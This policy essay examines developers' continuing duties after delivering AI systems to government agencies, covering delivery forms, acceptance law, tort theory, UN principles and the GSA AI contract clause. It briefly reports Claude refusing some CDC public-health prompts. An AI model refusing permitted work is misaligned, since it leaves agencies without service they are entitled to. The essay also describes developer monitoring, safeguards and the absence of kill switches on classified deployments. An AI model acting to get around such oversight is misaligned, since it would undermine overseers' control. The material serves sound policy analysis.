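# What AI developers should still owe after handing systems to government customers

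## How governments take delivery of AI systems

Governments buy AI systems for work that ranges from recruiting and logistics to intelligence analysis and military targeting. Most of these systems come from private companies. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the US military as by and large renting its access to AI. The company that trained a model normally keeps the training data, the full test results and the engineers who know how to change it. A continuing duty is an obligation that this company still has after handover, the point at which the government accepts the system and begins to use it. The company's duties depend on the contract and the law around it, and its ability to meet them depends a good deal on the form in which it delivered the system.

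### The parties

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency receives more disability claims than its examiners can review, so it buys a system that reads each medical file and sends the claim to a fast queue, an ordinary queue or a queue for more evidence. The company that trained the language model inside the system is the developer. If a second company built that model into claims software and sold the software to the government, that company is the integrator. The agency is the government body that buys and operates the system, and it is responsible for the decisions.

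A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces rules for a product without being its customer. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A claims-sorting model has no obvious equivalent regulator, so the agency has to judge its own purchase. The people the agency uses the system on, in this case the claimants, sign no contract and usually cannot tell which model sorted their file. They are the first to be harmed if their file goes into the wrong queue.

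### Five forms of delivery

In the most familiar arrangement, the developer hosts the model, and agency staff send it text (a prompt) over a network and get an answer back. The developer can log the traffic, swap the model or close the account, within whatever limits it has agreed to. It can also monitor use as it happens. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency that uses a commercial version is also subject to its limits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with partner companies and the government to make the model usable for public health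 work.

With a government cloud, an agency reaches the model through a cloud provider, which hosts it in data centres run for public-sector customers under stricter security rules. In the United States, such services need authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP. Claude received authorisation in June 2025 for the highest levels that cover unclassified information. The authorisation covers the security of the cloud service, not how well the model does a task such as sorting disability claims. How much the developer can see or switch off depends on contracts among the developer, the cloud provider and the agency, which outsiders seldom get to read.

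On an isolated classified network, the developer can be left with no way to monitor its model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, is the best-documented example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model and afterwards cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed copy. Anthropic cannot view the prompts either. A monitoring tool inside Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot update the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Defense Department test before the department approves it for operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had already told an appeals court in April that it has no "kill switch". This account rests on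 Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court nevertheless accepted in September that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. That fear is compatible with a developer being unable to change the running copy, because the developer still trains the next model and so keeps some influence over what the agency will be using next year.

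Who controls a system depends on more than whether the deployment is classified. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud. OpenAI says it operates the "safety stack", the layer of safeguards around the model, and can update the classifiers that check how the department uses the system. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government on site. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, but if its account is right, it can see a good deal that Anthropic cannot for the same customer.

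Open weights leave the developer with the least control after delivery. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. When a developer publishes them, an agency can download the file and run the model on its own machines. The developer cannot access that copy or see how the agency uses it, and may not even know the agency has it.

Finally, the model may arrive inside an integrator's product. The data analytics company Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military, which uses the command and control platform in many targeting operations. Toh and Mullins report that the platform's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In such cases, the developer's rights may lie in a commercial agreement with the integrator that the government never signed. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points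 out that even if the developer also has a direct deal with the government, that deal may not fully determine how the military uses the model. Buyers can also miss how much AI they are getting. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) describes military AI as typically a component of a larger system. One weapon system may contain several AI parts, and some may arrive as upgrades to equipment the military already owns.

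The table gives the usual position for each form. A contract can change most of the entries.

| Form of delivery | Can the developer see use? | Can it change the model? | Can it cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the developer hosts | Yes, within agreed privacy limits | Yes, unless the contract fixes a version | Yes |
| Government cloud | Only what the contracts let through | Usually by supplying a new version | Often only through the cloud provider |
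| Isolated classified network | No for Claude Gov; OpenAI says it can verify use in its classified cloud | Claude Gov: only by supplying a replacement, which others test first | Claude Gov: no; OpenAI says it could terminate for breach |
| Open weights | No | No, though it can publish a new version | No |
| Integrator's product | Usually only what the integrator passes on | Depends on who runs the model | Through its contract with the integrator, if at all |

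### Acceptance and hidden defects

In US federal contracting, the legal form of handover is called acceptance. Agencies have been applying a rewritten version of the main rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), through their own "deviations" since 2025, and the council that maintains it proposed formal amendments in June 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rewritten quality-assurance rules in the *FAR Overhaul* define acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of supplies, or approves services, on the government's behalf. By accepting, the government acknowledges that what it received conforms to the contract.

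A government customer cannot easily take back its acceptance of a system. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the standard clause for larger fixed-price supply contracts, makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. Any other defect present at acceptance is patent.

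Whether acceptance protects the seller depends on whether the government had a fair chance to find the fault. Suppose the benefits agency tries its new system on 500 old claims. If the system misreads every scanned letter and the trial results show it, the agency should have objected then, and the seller is entitled to treat the sale as finished. But suppose the system underrates multiple sclerosis, which often comes and goes, but only when the file also mentions a recent return to work. The 500 files may include two such people. No sensible inspection would have caught that fault, so acceptance does not protect the seller. The government can require correction or replacement at no extra price, or repayment of a fair share of the price. If the seller fails to act and has still not corrected that failure ten days after being notified of it, the government may have the work done elsewhere and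 charge the seller for it.

This exception only partly fits AI because it covers only faults that existed at acceptance. A deployed model that never changes has had its flaws from the first day, so a flaw that surfaces in month ten may well qualify. But if doctors adopt a new test for multiple sclerosis and the model starts misjudging files that mention it, the agency would struggle to show that anything was defective at handover. The remedies also depend on the government finding the fault and giving notice. The clause does not require the seller to look for defects after acceptance or to disclose the ones it finds.

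Most federal AI purchases do not use that clause because they follow the rules for commercial products. Under those rules, the government must rely on the seller's existing quality system instead of doing its own testing before delivery, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. The Federal Acquisition Regulation describes commercial acceptance as based on the contractor's assurances, but contracting officers must write in other inspection procedures for complex products in critical uses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items* (2010), the government must use its rights after acceptance within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the item's condition substantially changes. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 25-21* lists this clause among those that the overhaul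 keeps, with edits. If an agency further trains its copy of a model on its own claims data, the seller will probably argue that the item has changed.

### Contracts outside the rulebook

"Other transaction" agreements are contracts that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not govern. Agencies use them for research, prototypes and some production. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the Defense Department used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

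Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can by default direct changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A contractor that disagrees must usually keep working and claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. Other transaction agreements fall outside that statute, and Tillipman stresses that their remedies and dispute procedures exist only as far as the parties negotiated them. Acceptance terms and the exception for latent defects also depend on what the parties negotiated. A prototype agreement could require a developer to monitor its model for years, which no standard inspection clause does. It could also omit monitoring entirely, and outsiders would need the full text to know.

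Agencies that follow the standard procurement rules may have less room to bargain than this contrast suggests. Many get AI as an add-on to office software they already license, so negotiating new terms for the AI means reopening the whole software deal. Others order from a central schedule and accept the terms the General Services Administration negotiated. The GSA has drafted its own AI clause.

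### Five duties, one faulty model

Monitoring means collecting and checking evidence of how the system performs in use. With the claims model that underrates multiple sclerosis, someone compares the model's queues with the examiners' eventual decisions and notices that claimants with the disease wait too long. Incident reporting means sending an account of a harmful event or near miss to a body named in a rule, for instance after a claimant goes without treatment while the file sits in the wrong queue. Warning means telling the system's users about a danger, so the developer writes to every agency it knows to be running the model. Patching means changing the system in use to correct the fault. Withdrawal means that the agency's use of the system, or its access to it, ends.

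A single fault can call for all five, so they are easy to confuse. Developers report to an authority what has happened, and warn users of what may happen. A developer that finds the multiple sclerosis problem in its own laboratory tests therefore has a reason to warn users before there is any incident to report. A patch makes the system sort future claims correctly but doesn't help people already waiting in the wrong queue. Governments may also withdraw a system because of price or politics rather than a fault, and withdrawal sends all the claims back to the examiners.

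How a system is delivered determines much of what its developer can do alone. If the developer hosts the model, it could spot odd patterns, but it would still need the examiners' decisions to know which queue was right. If the agency downloaded open weights, the developer can post a public warning but cannot be sure that the agency reads it.

### Device regulation and product liability

A medical-device postmarket regime is the set of duties a manufacturer has once its device is on the market. In the United States, the FDA requires evidence of safety and effectiveness before the riskiest devices can be sold. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer only has to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, and many low-risk devices need no review. After sale, manufacturers must keep complaint files, report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and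 tell it when they correct or remove devices to reduce a health risk. The FDA can also order a study of a device in use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has a standard clause that requires contractors to report nonconforming items, but contracting officers must leave it out when they buy devices covered by the FDA's reporting rules. They must also leave it out of commercial purchases, so it does not cover a claims-sorting model bought commercially, and no agency like the FDA receives reports about the model.

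Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker or seller of a product, even if they have no contract. In the United States it is mostly state law. A negligence claim requires showing that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, even a careful maker can lose if the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it; many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Failure to warn means that the maker left out instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, and that including them would have made the product safer. A claimant with multiple sclerosis might argue that the model had a design defect because the developer should have trained it differently, or that the developer failed to warn the agency that the model handles relapsing illness badly.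 Either claim could fail, because courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Product liability also mainly covers bodily injury and damage to property, so a claimant whose only loss is a late benefit payment may have no case.

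## Why a developer might owe anything after the sale

Neither the standard inspection clause nor product liability law clearly obliges a developer to look after a claims model once an agency has accepted it, so anyone who thinks the developer still owes something has to argue for it.

A developer might owe something after the sale for four reasons. Developers learn of faults before their customers do. They alone can correct many of those faults. Agencies and the public come to depend on the system. And whoever can prevent a harm at the least expense should prevent it. These reasons support different duties, and only some of them may apply to a particular sale.

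### Developers hear about faults first

Suppose ten agencies use the same claims model. An examiner at one agency notices that the model keeps sending claims from people with multiple sclerosis to the wrong queue, and complains to the developer. The model has the same fault at the other nine agencies, but they have no reason to suspect it. Only the developer receives complaints from all ten, and it also has its own test results. Warning the other nine would take it little effort. Most people would accept that a seller who later learns that a product is dangerous should tell the buyers.

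Society as a whole is in much the same position as the nine agencies. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that society relies heavily, and largely unavoidably, on the leading developers to discover and understand the risks of their own models.

The main objection to any duty after the sale is that a government is a skilled buyer. It has lawyers, engineers and a large budget, so it can pay more for a warranty or accept the risk of hidden faults in return for a lower price. On this view, if it chose the cheaper contract, the developer owes only what it promised. Economists have a strong version of this point, which goes back to Ronald Coase. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law first made responsible.

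*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) accepts the Coase theorem but shows that costless bargaining requires perfect knowledge and no obstacles to negotiation. An agency cannot properly price a fault that nobody has found yet, especially if the developer will be the first to find it. The claimants also take no part in the negotiation. Governments accept risks on behalf of their citizens all the time, so the claimants' absence alone doesn't show that the developer owes anything after the sale. But an agency can only accept a risk knowingly if somebody tells it what the risk is.

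Governments also vary in expertise. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), which drew on more than 75 written submissions, describes an imbalance of expertise between states and suppliers. Procurement staff have little time to question what vendors tell them. A defence ministry with its own test laboratory is better able to question them than a small benefits office, and may reasonably buy less help, but it still needs to hear what the developer learns after the sale.

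Ramakrishnan points out that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a developer only has to warn about faults it knows of, it may reduce its legal risk by not looking for them. A duty to warn therefore needs to come with some duty to investigate, and someone outside the company has to check that the developer does so. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should make sure developers investigate properly.

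### Developers can correct what agencies cannot

An agency that learns of the multiple sclerosis fault can work around it, for instance by sending every such file to an examiner, but usually only the developer can retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, uses a similar argument to support its model bill for US states. The bill would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, based partly on who is able to test and safeguard the underlying model.

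A developer may be obliged to fix a model after handing it over because it made the model and, if it sold the model, took money for it. Being able to fix something does not by itself create an obligation. A passing engineer, for example, has no duty to mend a stranger's bridge.

The opposing argument, from sovereignty, is that elected governments should control public systems, not companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then dictate which missions it could fly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Both were writing about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models.

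They object to a supplier deciding what the government may do, but most continuing duties don't involve that. If Lockheed Martin told the air force about a crack it had found in a wing part, it would not be choosing missions, and the air force would have more control over its aircraft. The same is true of a developer that reports a fault in a claims model. The objection is stronger against a patch that the developer installs on its own authority, and stronger still against cutting off access.

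A government can also impose the duties itself. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that states should write repeated legal reviews and required changes into supply contracts. The manufacturer would then owe continuing compliance under the contract. Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide what companies must or must not build into AI systems they sell to the government. A company that carries out a duty set by a legislature is hardly exercising a private veto. The sovereignty objection is therefore much more about who should define the duties than about whether there should be any.

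### Agencies come to depend on the system

Two years after handover, the benefits agency has moved its file-sorting staff to other work, and some have left. It would have to hire people to go back to the old process, and switching to another model would require a new purchase and new tests. It may also have few good alternatives. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reports that only a few large businesses develop AI, which often locks public buyers in to one vendor, although open-source models have begun to give them more options. Claimants have even less choice, because they can't take their claim to a different benefits agency.

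An agency's dependence supports duties that the other premises do not, such as giving notice before support ends and helping the agency switch to another system. The case for these duties is stronger if the developer encouraged that dependence, for example by selling the model as fit for long-term public service.

A developer that stays responsible for the claims system also keeps influence over it. To watch over the system, it needs records of how the system behaves and regular contact with the people who run it. If its engineers raise the threshold for the fast queue to reduce reported errors, they also change how long sick people wait for money, which is a policy decision. Over time, the better the developer looks after the system, the fewer people at the agency will know how to do it themselves.

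This objection is harder to answer than the sovereignty objection, because it applies even when everyone acts in good faith. Part of the answer is to separate advice from decisions. The developer would have to report the fault and set out the options, and the agency would choose among them and keep enough staff to understand the choice. That would limit the developer's influence but not remove it. However, ending the developer's involvement at handover wouldn't make the agency independent either, because the agency would still rely on a model it cannot repair.

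### The cheapest cost avoider

The last premise comes from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman calls it the most important work of tort theory in fifty years. (Tort is the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability.) According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi held that the law should minimise the total of three costs: the harm from accidents plus the expense of avoiding them, the cost of how the losses are spread, and the cost of running the legal system. He proposed to do this by placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", whether or not that party was at fault.

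The older approach bases liability on fault. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. He expressed this as B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss.

Some invented figures show how the two approaches differ. Suppose the multiple sclerosis fault has a one in ten chance each year of doing $2 million of harm at any agency that uses the model, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year per agency. An agency could prevent it by paying doctors $150,000 a year to re-read files. The developer could prevent it for every customer by spending $300,000 a year on testing and correction. For simplicity, assume either precaution works completely. The table gives the total yearly cost of precautions and expected harm across the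 developer and all agencies.

| Who takes the precaution | One agency uses the model | Ten agencies use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Each agency | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The developer | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Both | $450,000 | $1,800,000 |

With ten agencies, everyone is at fault under Hand's formula if nobody acts. Each agency has skipped a $150,000 precaution against $200,000 of expected harm, and the developer has skipped a $300,000 precaution against $2 million. But if everyone took care, the agencies' combined $1.5 million would be wasted, because the developer's precaution would prevent the same harm. Calabresi's test assigns the duty to the developer, who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. With one agency, the duty falls on the agency instead, and the developer's precaution would cost more than the harm it would prevent. So the cost premise supports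 much stronger duties for a model that a company sells to many governments than for one it built for a single ministry.

In practice, nobody will have such neat figures. Pardolesi and Tassone quote a later version of the test, under which the court identifies the party in the best position to weigh accident costs against avoidance costs "and to act on that decision once it is made". The court does not have to work out whether the accident was worth preventing. Calabresi and Melamed add that when even the best-placed party is unclear, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay someone else to act. In the one-agency case, holding the developer liable would put the cost on the wrong party, but the developer could pay the agency $150,000 to re-read the files and come out $50,000 ahead. Thousands of claimants could never organise such a payment.

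People disagree about who is the "cheapest avoider" of AI harms, meaning the party that could prevent them at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from a model. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked. The paper suggests, as a rough starting point, looking to developers and deployers for unpredictable failures and to users for deliberate misuse. Jack Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute in 2024, argued that AI providers are unlikely to be the cheapest avoiders when a securities firm breaks securities law with a generic model. A benefits agency likewise knows benefits law better than its supplier does. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make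 AI enterprises pay for all physical injuries that arise from AI systems, but counts both manufacturers and deployers as AI enterprises, which leaves open how to divide liability between developer and agency.

Duties also cost money. The developer will add its $300,000 to the price, but a small company with two customers may be unable to pass on its own costs and still win contracts. If such companies leave the market, agencies will have fewer suppliers and the lock-in will get worse. Defenders of the duties can reply that claimants were already paying for the harm, and that ten agencies can each absorb another $30,000 more easily than a sick person can go months without income. That is a good reply about price, but it does little for the small supplier. The sensible course for that company is to scale the duty to the number of people affected and the gravity of the harm, since almost any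 supplier can afford to send a warning but fewer can afford continuous monitoring.

Agencies might also grow careless if they know that someone else is watching. Their carelessness does not matter in the table, where the agency's precaution is redundant once the developer acts. But real precautions often work only together. For example, the developer may need the examiners' decisions to check the model's answers, and the agency has less reason to collect and send those decisions if the developer bears the entire loss. It makes more sense for the agency to compare the model's queues with its own final decisions and report the mismatches, and for the developer to investigate and correct them. If the agency never reported anything, the developer would then owe less for faults that only those reports could have revealed.

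A duty can rest on grounds other than cost. Calabresi and Melamed list the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice alongside efficiency. Some scholars go further and see tort law as a private matter between the injured person and whoever injured them. On that view, a developer that wronged a claimant owes her something even if the agency could have prevented the harm for less. Calabresi (2014) set out to correct this view in *A Broader View of the Cathedral*.

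### Responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles

The 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights support a similar conclusion without relying on cost. Under them, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm. They should also try to prevent or reduce harm that is "directly linked" to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. Business relationships include those with state bodies, so a developer keeps some responsibility after it hands its model to a government customer.

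The company's central task is due diligence, which means finding out what harm it may be involved in, acting on it, checking whether the action worked and telling people about it. This should be ongoing, because risks change as the company's operations and surroundings change. What the company has to do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to the harm, it should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the other party does, to reduce any harm that remains. If the harm is only linked to its product, it should use whatever leverage it has and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

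Under this scheme, a developer that trained a model badly has probably contributed to the delays that follow. If the agency uses a sound model to carry out a harsh policy, the link between the developer and the results is weaker. Small companies have the same responsibility as large ones but may meet it by simpler means.

OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) applied this reasoning to the use of technology products. Some suppliers already work this way, and IPIS's *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* (2025) describes technology firms such as Ericsson as quite advanced in assessing risks on the customer's side.

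The Guiding Principles have considerable limits. They are separate from legal liability, so a claimant cannot sue under them. They do not require a company to provide a remedy when its product is merely linked to a harm, and they set no deadline for a patch or a warning. BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* points out that suppliers that sell through partners often cannot see who ends up with a product or how they use it. Secrecy makes this worse in defence and intelligence work. CSR.dk's *Applying the UNGPs to Technology* describes practitioners still exploring how vendors, integrators and customers should share responsibility for remedies.

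### Four test cases

When an agency downloads open weights without telling the developer, the developer may still be the first to hear about general faults, from its own tests or from other users. It can train a better version but can't install it for the agency. The agency depends on the model, though the developer never agreed to that and may have earned nothing from it. If a fault affects every copy, one public notice from the developer takes far less work than separate investigations by every user. So the developer still has a duty to publish warnings, and perhaps also a corrected version if it is still maintaining the model. It has no duty to monitor this agency's use or report its incidents, because it can't see them. The agency can most easily prevent problems specific to its own work, and it should also check for the developer's notices.

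The knowledge premise is strongest when commercial customers expose a flaw in a model whose sister model runs on a classified network. The classified customer may have the same flaw and has had no chance to notice it. The developer may be unable to access the classified copy, as Anthropic is with Claude Gov, but it can train a replacement. The agency may depend on the model for urgent work. A warning is worthwhile even if the developer doesn't know whether the flaw carried over. If the chance is one in twenty and the harm would be $2 million, the expected harm is $100,000, while a notice and a suggested test would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars. The developer should warn the agency promptly through a secure channel, say what it has not confirmed, and offer a corrected model if the test finds the flaw. The agency must still do the monitoring. The sovereignty objection hardly applies,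 since the government learns more and gives up nothing.

**The agency refuses a patch.** It may have good reasons: a new version needs testing, and a patch for one illness can disrupt results for another. Once the developer has explained the fault and supplied the patch, the agency knows about the problem and usually controls the system. It can also most easily prevent harm, by installing the patch or sending the affected files to examiners. The developer has then done most of what it owes, but it should still make sure that the agency understands the consequences of refusing, and warn it again if the danger proves worse than first thought. Forcing the patch on a hosted system would raise the sovereignty objection. But the claimants never agreed to the refusal, and they still depend on the system. Under the Guiding Principles, the developer should therefore keep using what leverage it has,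 and leave only after considering how that would affect the claimants.

**The system works as designed, but its lawful use is harmful.** Suppose a legislature decides that claims with few medical records go to the back of the line. The model applies the rule correctly, and people who could not afford doctors wait longest. The developer has no fault to find or correct. The agency knows more about the effects, and the legislature can end them by changing the rule. People do depend on the system, but the harm comes from the policy. Three of the four premises mostly don't hold, so the developer has no duty to patch the system or issue defect warnings. If it happens to notice the pattern in data it already holds, it should tell the agency.

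Under the Guiding Principles, the responsibility to respect human rights exists over and above compliance with national law, so a developer should press for change and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. Rozenshtein's position also allows a company to refuse work it objects to, and allows the government to find another vendor. He expects the government to do so, which leaves a single developer with little leverage. He also warns that "lawful" now covers more than it once did, because surveillance law dates from before AI could monitor millions of people at once. He wants Congress to write new rules, which a developer cannot do.

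## Duties written into the contract

An agency can write a developer's duties after handover into its purchase contract, even where no legislature or court has settled what those duties are. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the central contracts that other US agencies order from, has done this in clause 552.239-7001, in effect since 19 October 2026. The clause binds the contractor, the company that signs with the government. If the benefits agency buys its claims software from an integrator, the integrator owes the duties, and the developer owes only what the integrator has passed on to it.

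### From the March draft to the final text

The GSA issued the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026, alongside an update to its central contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft covered all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term. It would have banned foreign AI systems, given the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company whose AI system it supplied or used. BSA, a software industry association, asked the GSA not to impose duties on service providers and operators that they "have no ability to implement". An integrator, for example, cannot retrain another company's model.

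A second draft followed on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as much narrower. The new draft applied only where a large language model processed government data, and exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The GSA dropped the broad licence and promised that contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets.

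Companies still objected. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked for a phased start. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had major complaints, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the entire clause.

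The GSA largely took Nvidia's advice. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text extends the contractor's obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. That limit makes sense for data security, which the clause is named after, but less so for faults in the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights and never handles government data may still know more about the model's faults than anyone else.

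The table shows how some of the main terms changed.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exemptions for common commercial products | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | Contractor must ensure the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
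| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor is responsible for their compliance | Contractor must use "due diligence" | Contractor must use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and remains responsible for carrying out the clause |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Cost of decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to put things right | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

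The clause covers productivity tools, which matters because many agencies get their AI as an add-on to office software. It also overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so a developer cannot cancel these duties in its standard terms. However, the clause does not cover a fraud detector or a risk score that contains no language model, although a fault in either could delay a sick person's benefits just as long.

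The GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its published regulations for a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that such a deviation lasts until the GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. Contracting officers must use the language in new purchases. They can choose to add it to existing contracts, but the GSA's rules allow this only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. A claims system bought in 2025 may therefore have none of these protections. The GSA planned to add the clause to its central schedule contracts through a routine update on 6 November.

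Formal rulemaking has yet to begin. GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), was labelled a proposed rule in the Federal Register, but GSA said it would use the notice to collect feedback before choosing between a deviation and a formal rule. In October, the dates for rulemaking were still unknown. Writing on 27 November in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) still treated the September text as current and rulemaking as a later step.

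### Notice when the model gets worse

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about what Will quotes as a "material change that materially increases" bias in the model's output, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found.

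Suppose the developer sells directly to the benefits agency and updates the claims model on 1 March so that it reads scanned letters faster. On 10 April its engineers find that the new version ranks relapsing illnesses lower than the old one did. The developer has seven days, until 17 April, to tell the agency, and by then the new version has been sorting claims for almost seven weeks. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the developer identifies the problem, so the agency gets no advance warning. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether a change is "material".

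A more serious gap is that the notice duty applies only when the service changes. The multiple sclerosis fault was in the model from the first day. If the developer discovers it in month ten, nothing about the service has changed, so on a natural reading the developer has nothing to report. The same is true when a model becomes less accurate because doctors have adopted a new test. The duty therefore mostly fails to cover the faults that a developer is most likely to learn about before its customers do.

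Under the March draft, the government could request documents on a system's known biases, limitations and performance. But the contractor only had to supply existing commercial documentation, so a fault that nobody had written up would stay hidden. An agency also has little reason to ask about a fault it does not suspect.

The incident-reporting deadlines do not fill the gap either. The March draft required the contractor to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, give daily updates until it was resolved, and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. According to PubKGroup, the June draft also requires notice within 72 hours. Federal law defines these incidents mainly as threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or as breaches of law or security policy. That definition covers a hacker copying claimants' medical files, but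 probably not a model that puts sick people in the wrong queue while working exactly as its engineers built it.

According to Wiley, the final text also requires the contractor to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. This is useful if, for example, the contractor discovers that a supplier trained a model on government files. It does little to address misjudged claims unless the misjudgement breaks some other term. A developer that made reasonable efforts to build an accurate model may not have violated anything if the model is still wrong about multiple sclerosis.

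### Time to test a replacement

Developers replace their models often, and a new version that is better on average can be worse for one agency's work. A contractor must therefore use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the old and new models at the same time before it discontinues or replaces the old one. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and the contractor should also supply the new model's documentation.

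During the 30 days' notice, the benefits agency could run old claims with known outcomes through both models and compare the queues. If it uses the same 500 files as before, which include only two multiple sclerosis cases, it will probably miss the fault again. It would do better with a standing collection of difficult cases, which its examiners could put together long before any replacement arrives. If they start when the notice comes, collecting the cases will take up much of the 30 days.

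"Reasonable efforts" is a weakness because a contractor that tries and fails to provide access has arguably done what it promised. Zava would not treat the term as a guarantee. The March draft already contained the same qualifier, and it did not define a major or a minor version. If the final text doesn't either, whether the agency gets 30 days or 15 could depend on how the developer numbers its versions.

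The final text also covers models that the contractor does not control. If a third party is retiring the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make "best efforts" to provide access to the successor once it is available. The March draft held the contractor to the ordinary successor period no matter who owned the model, which an integrator might have been unable to meet.

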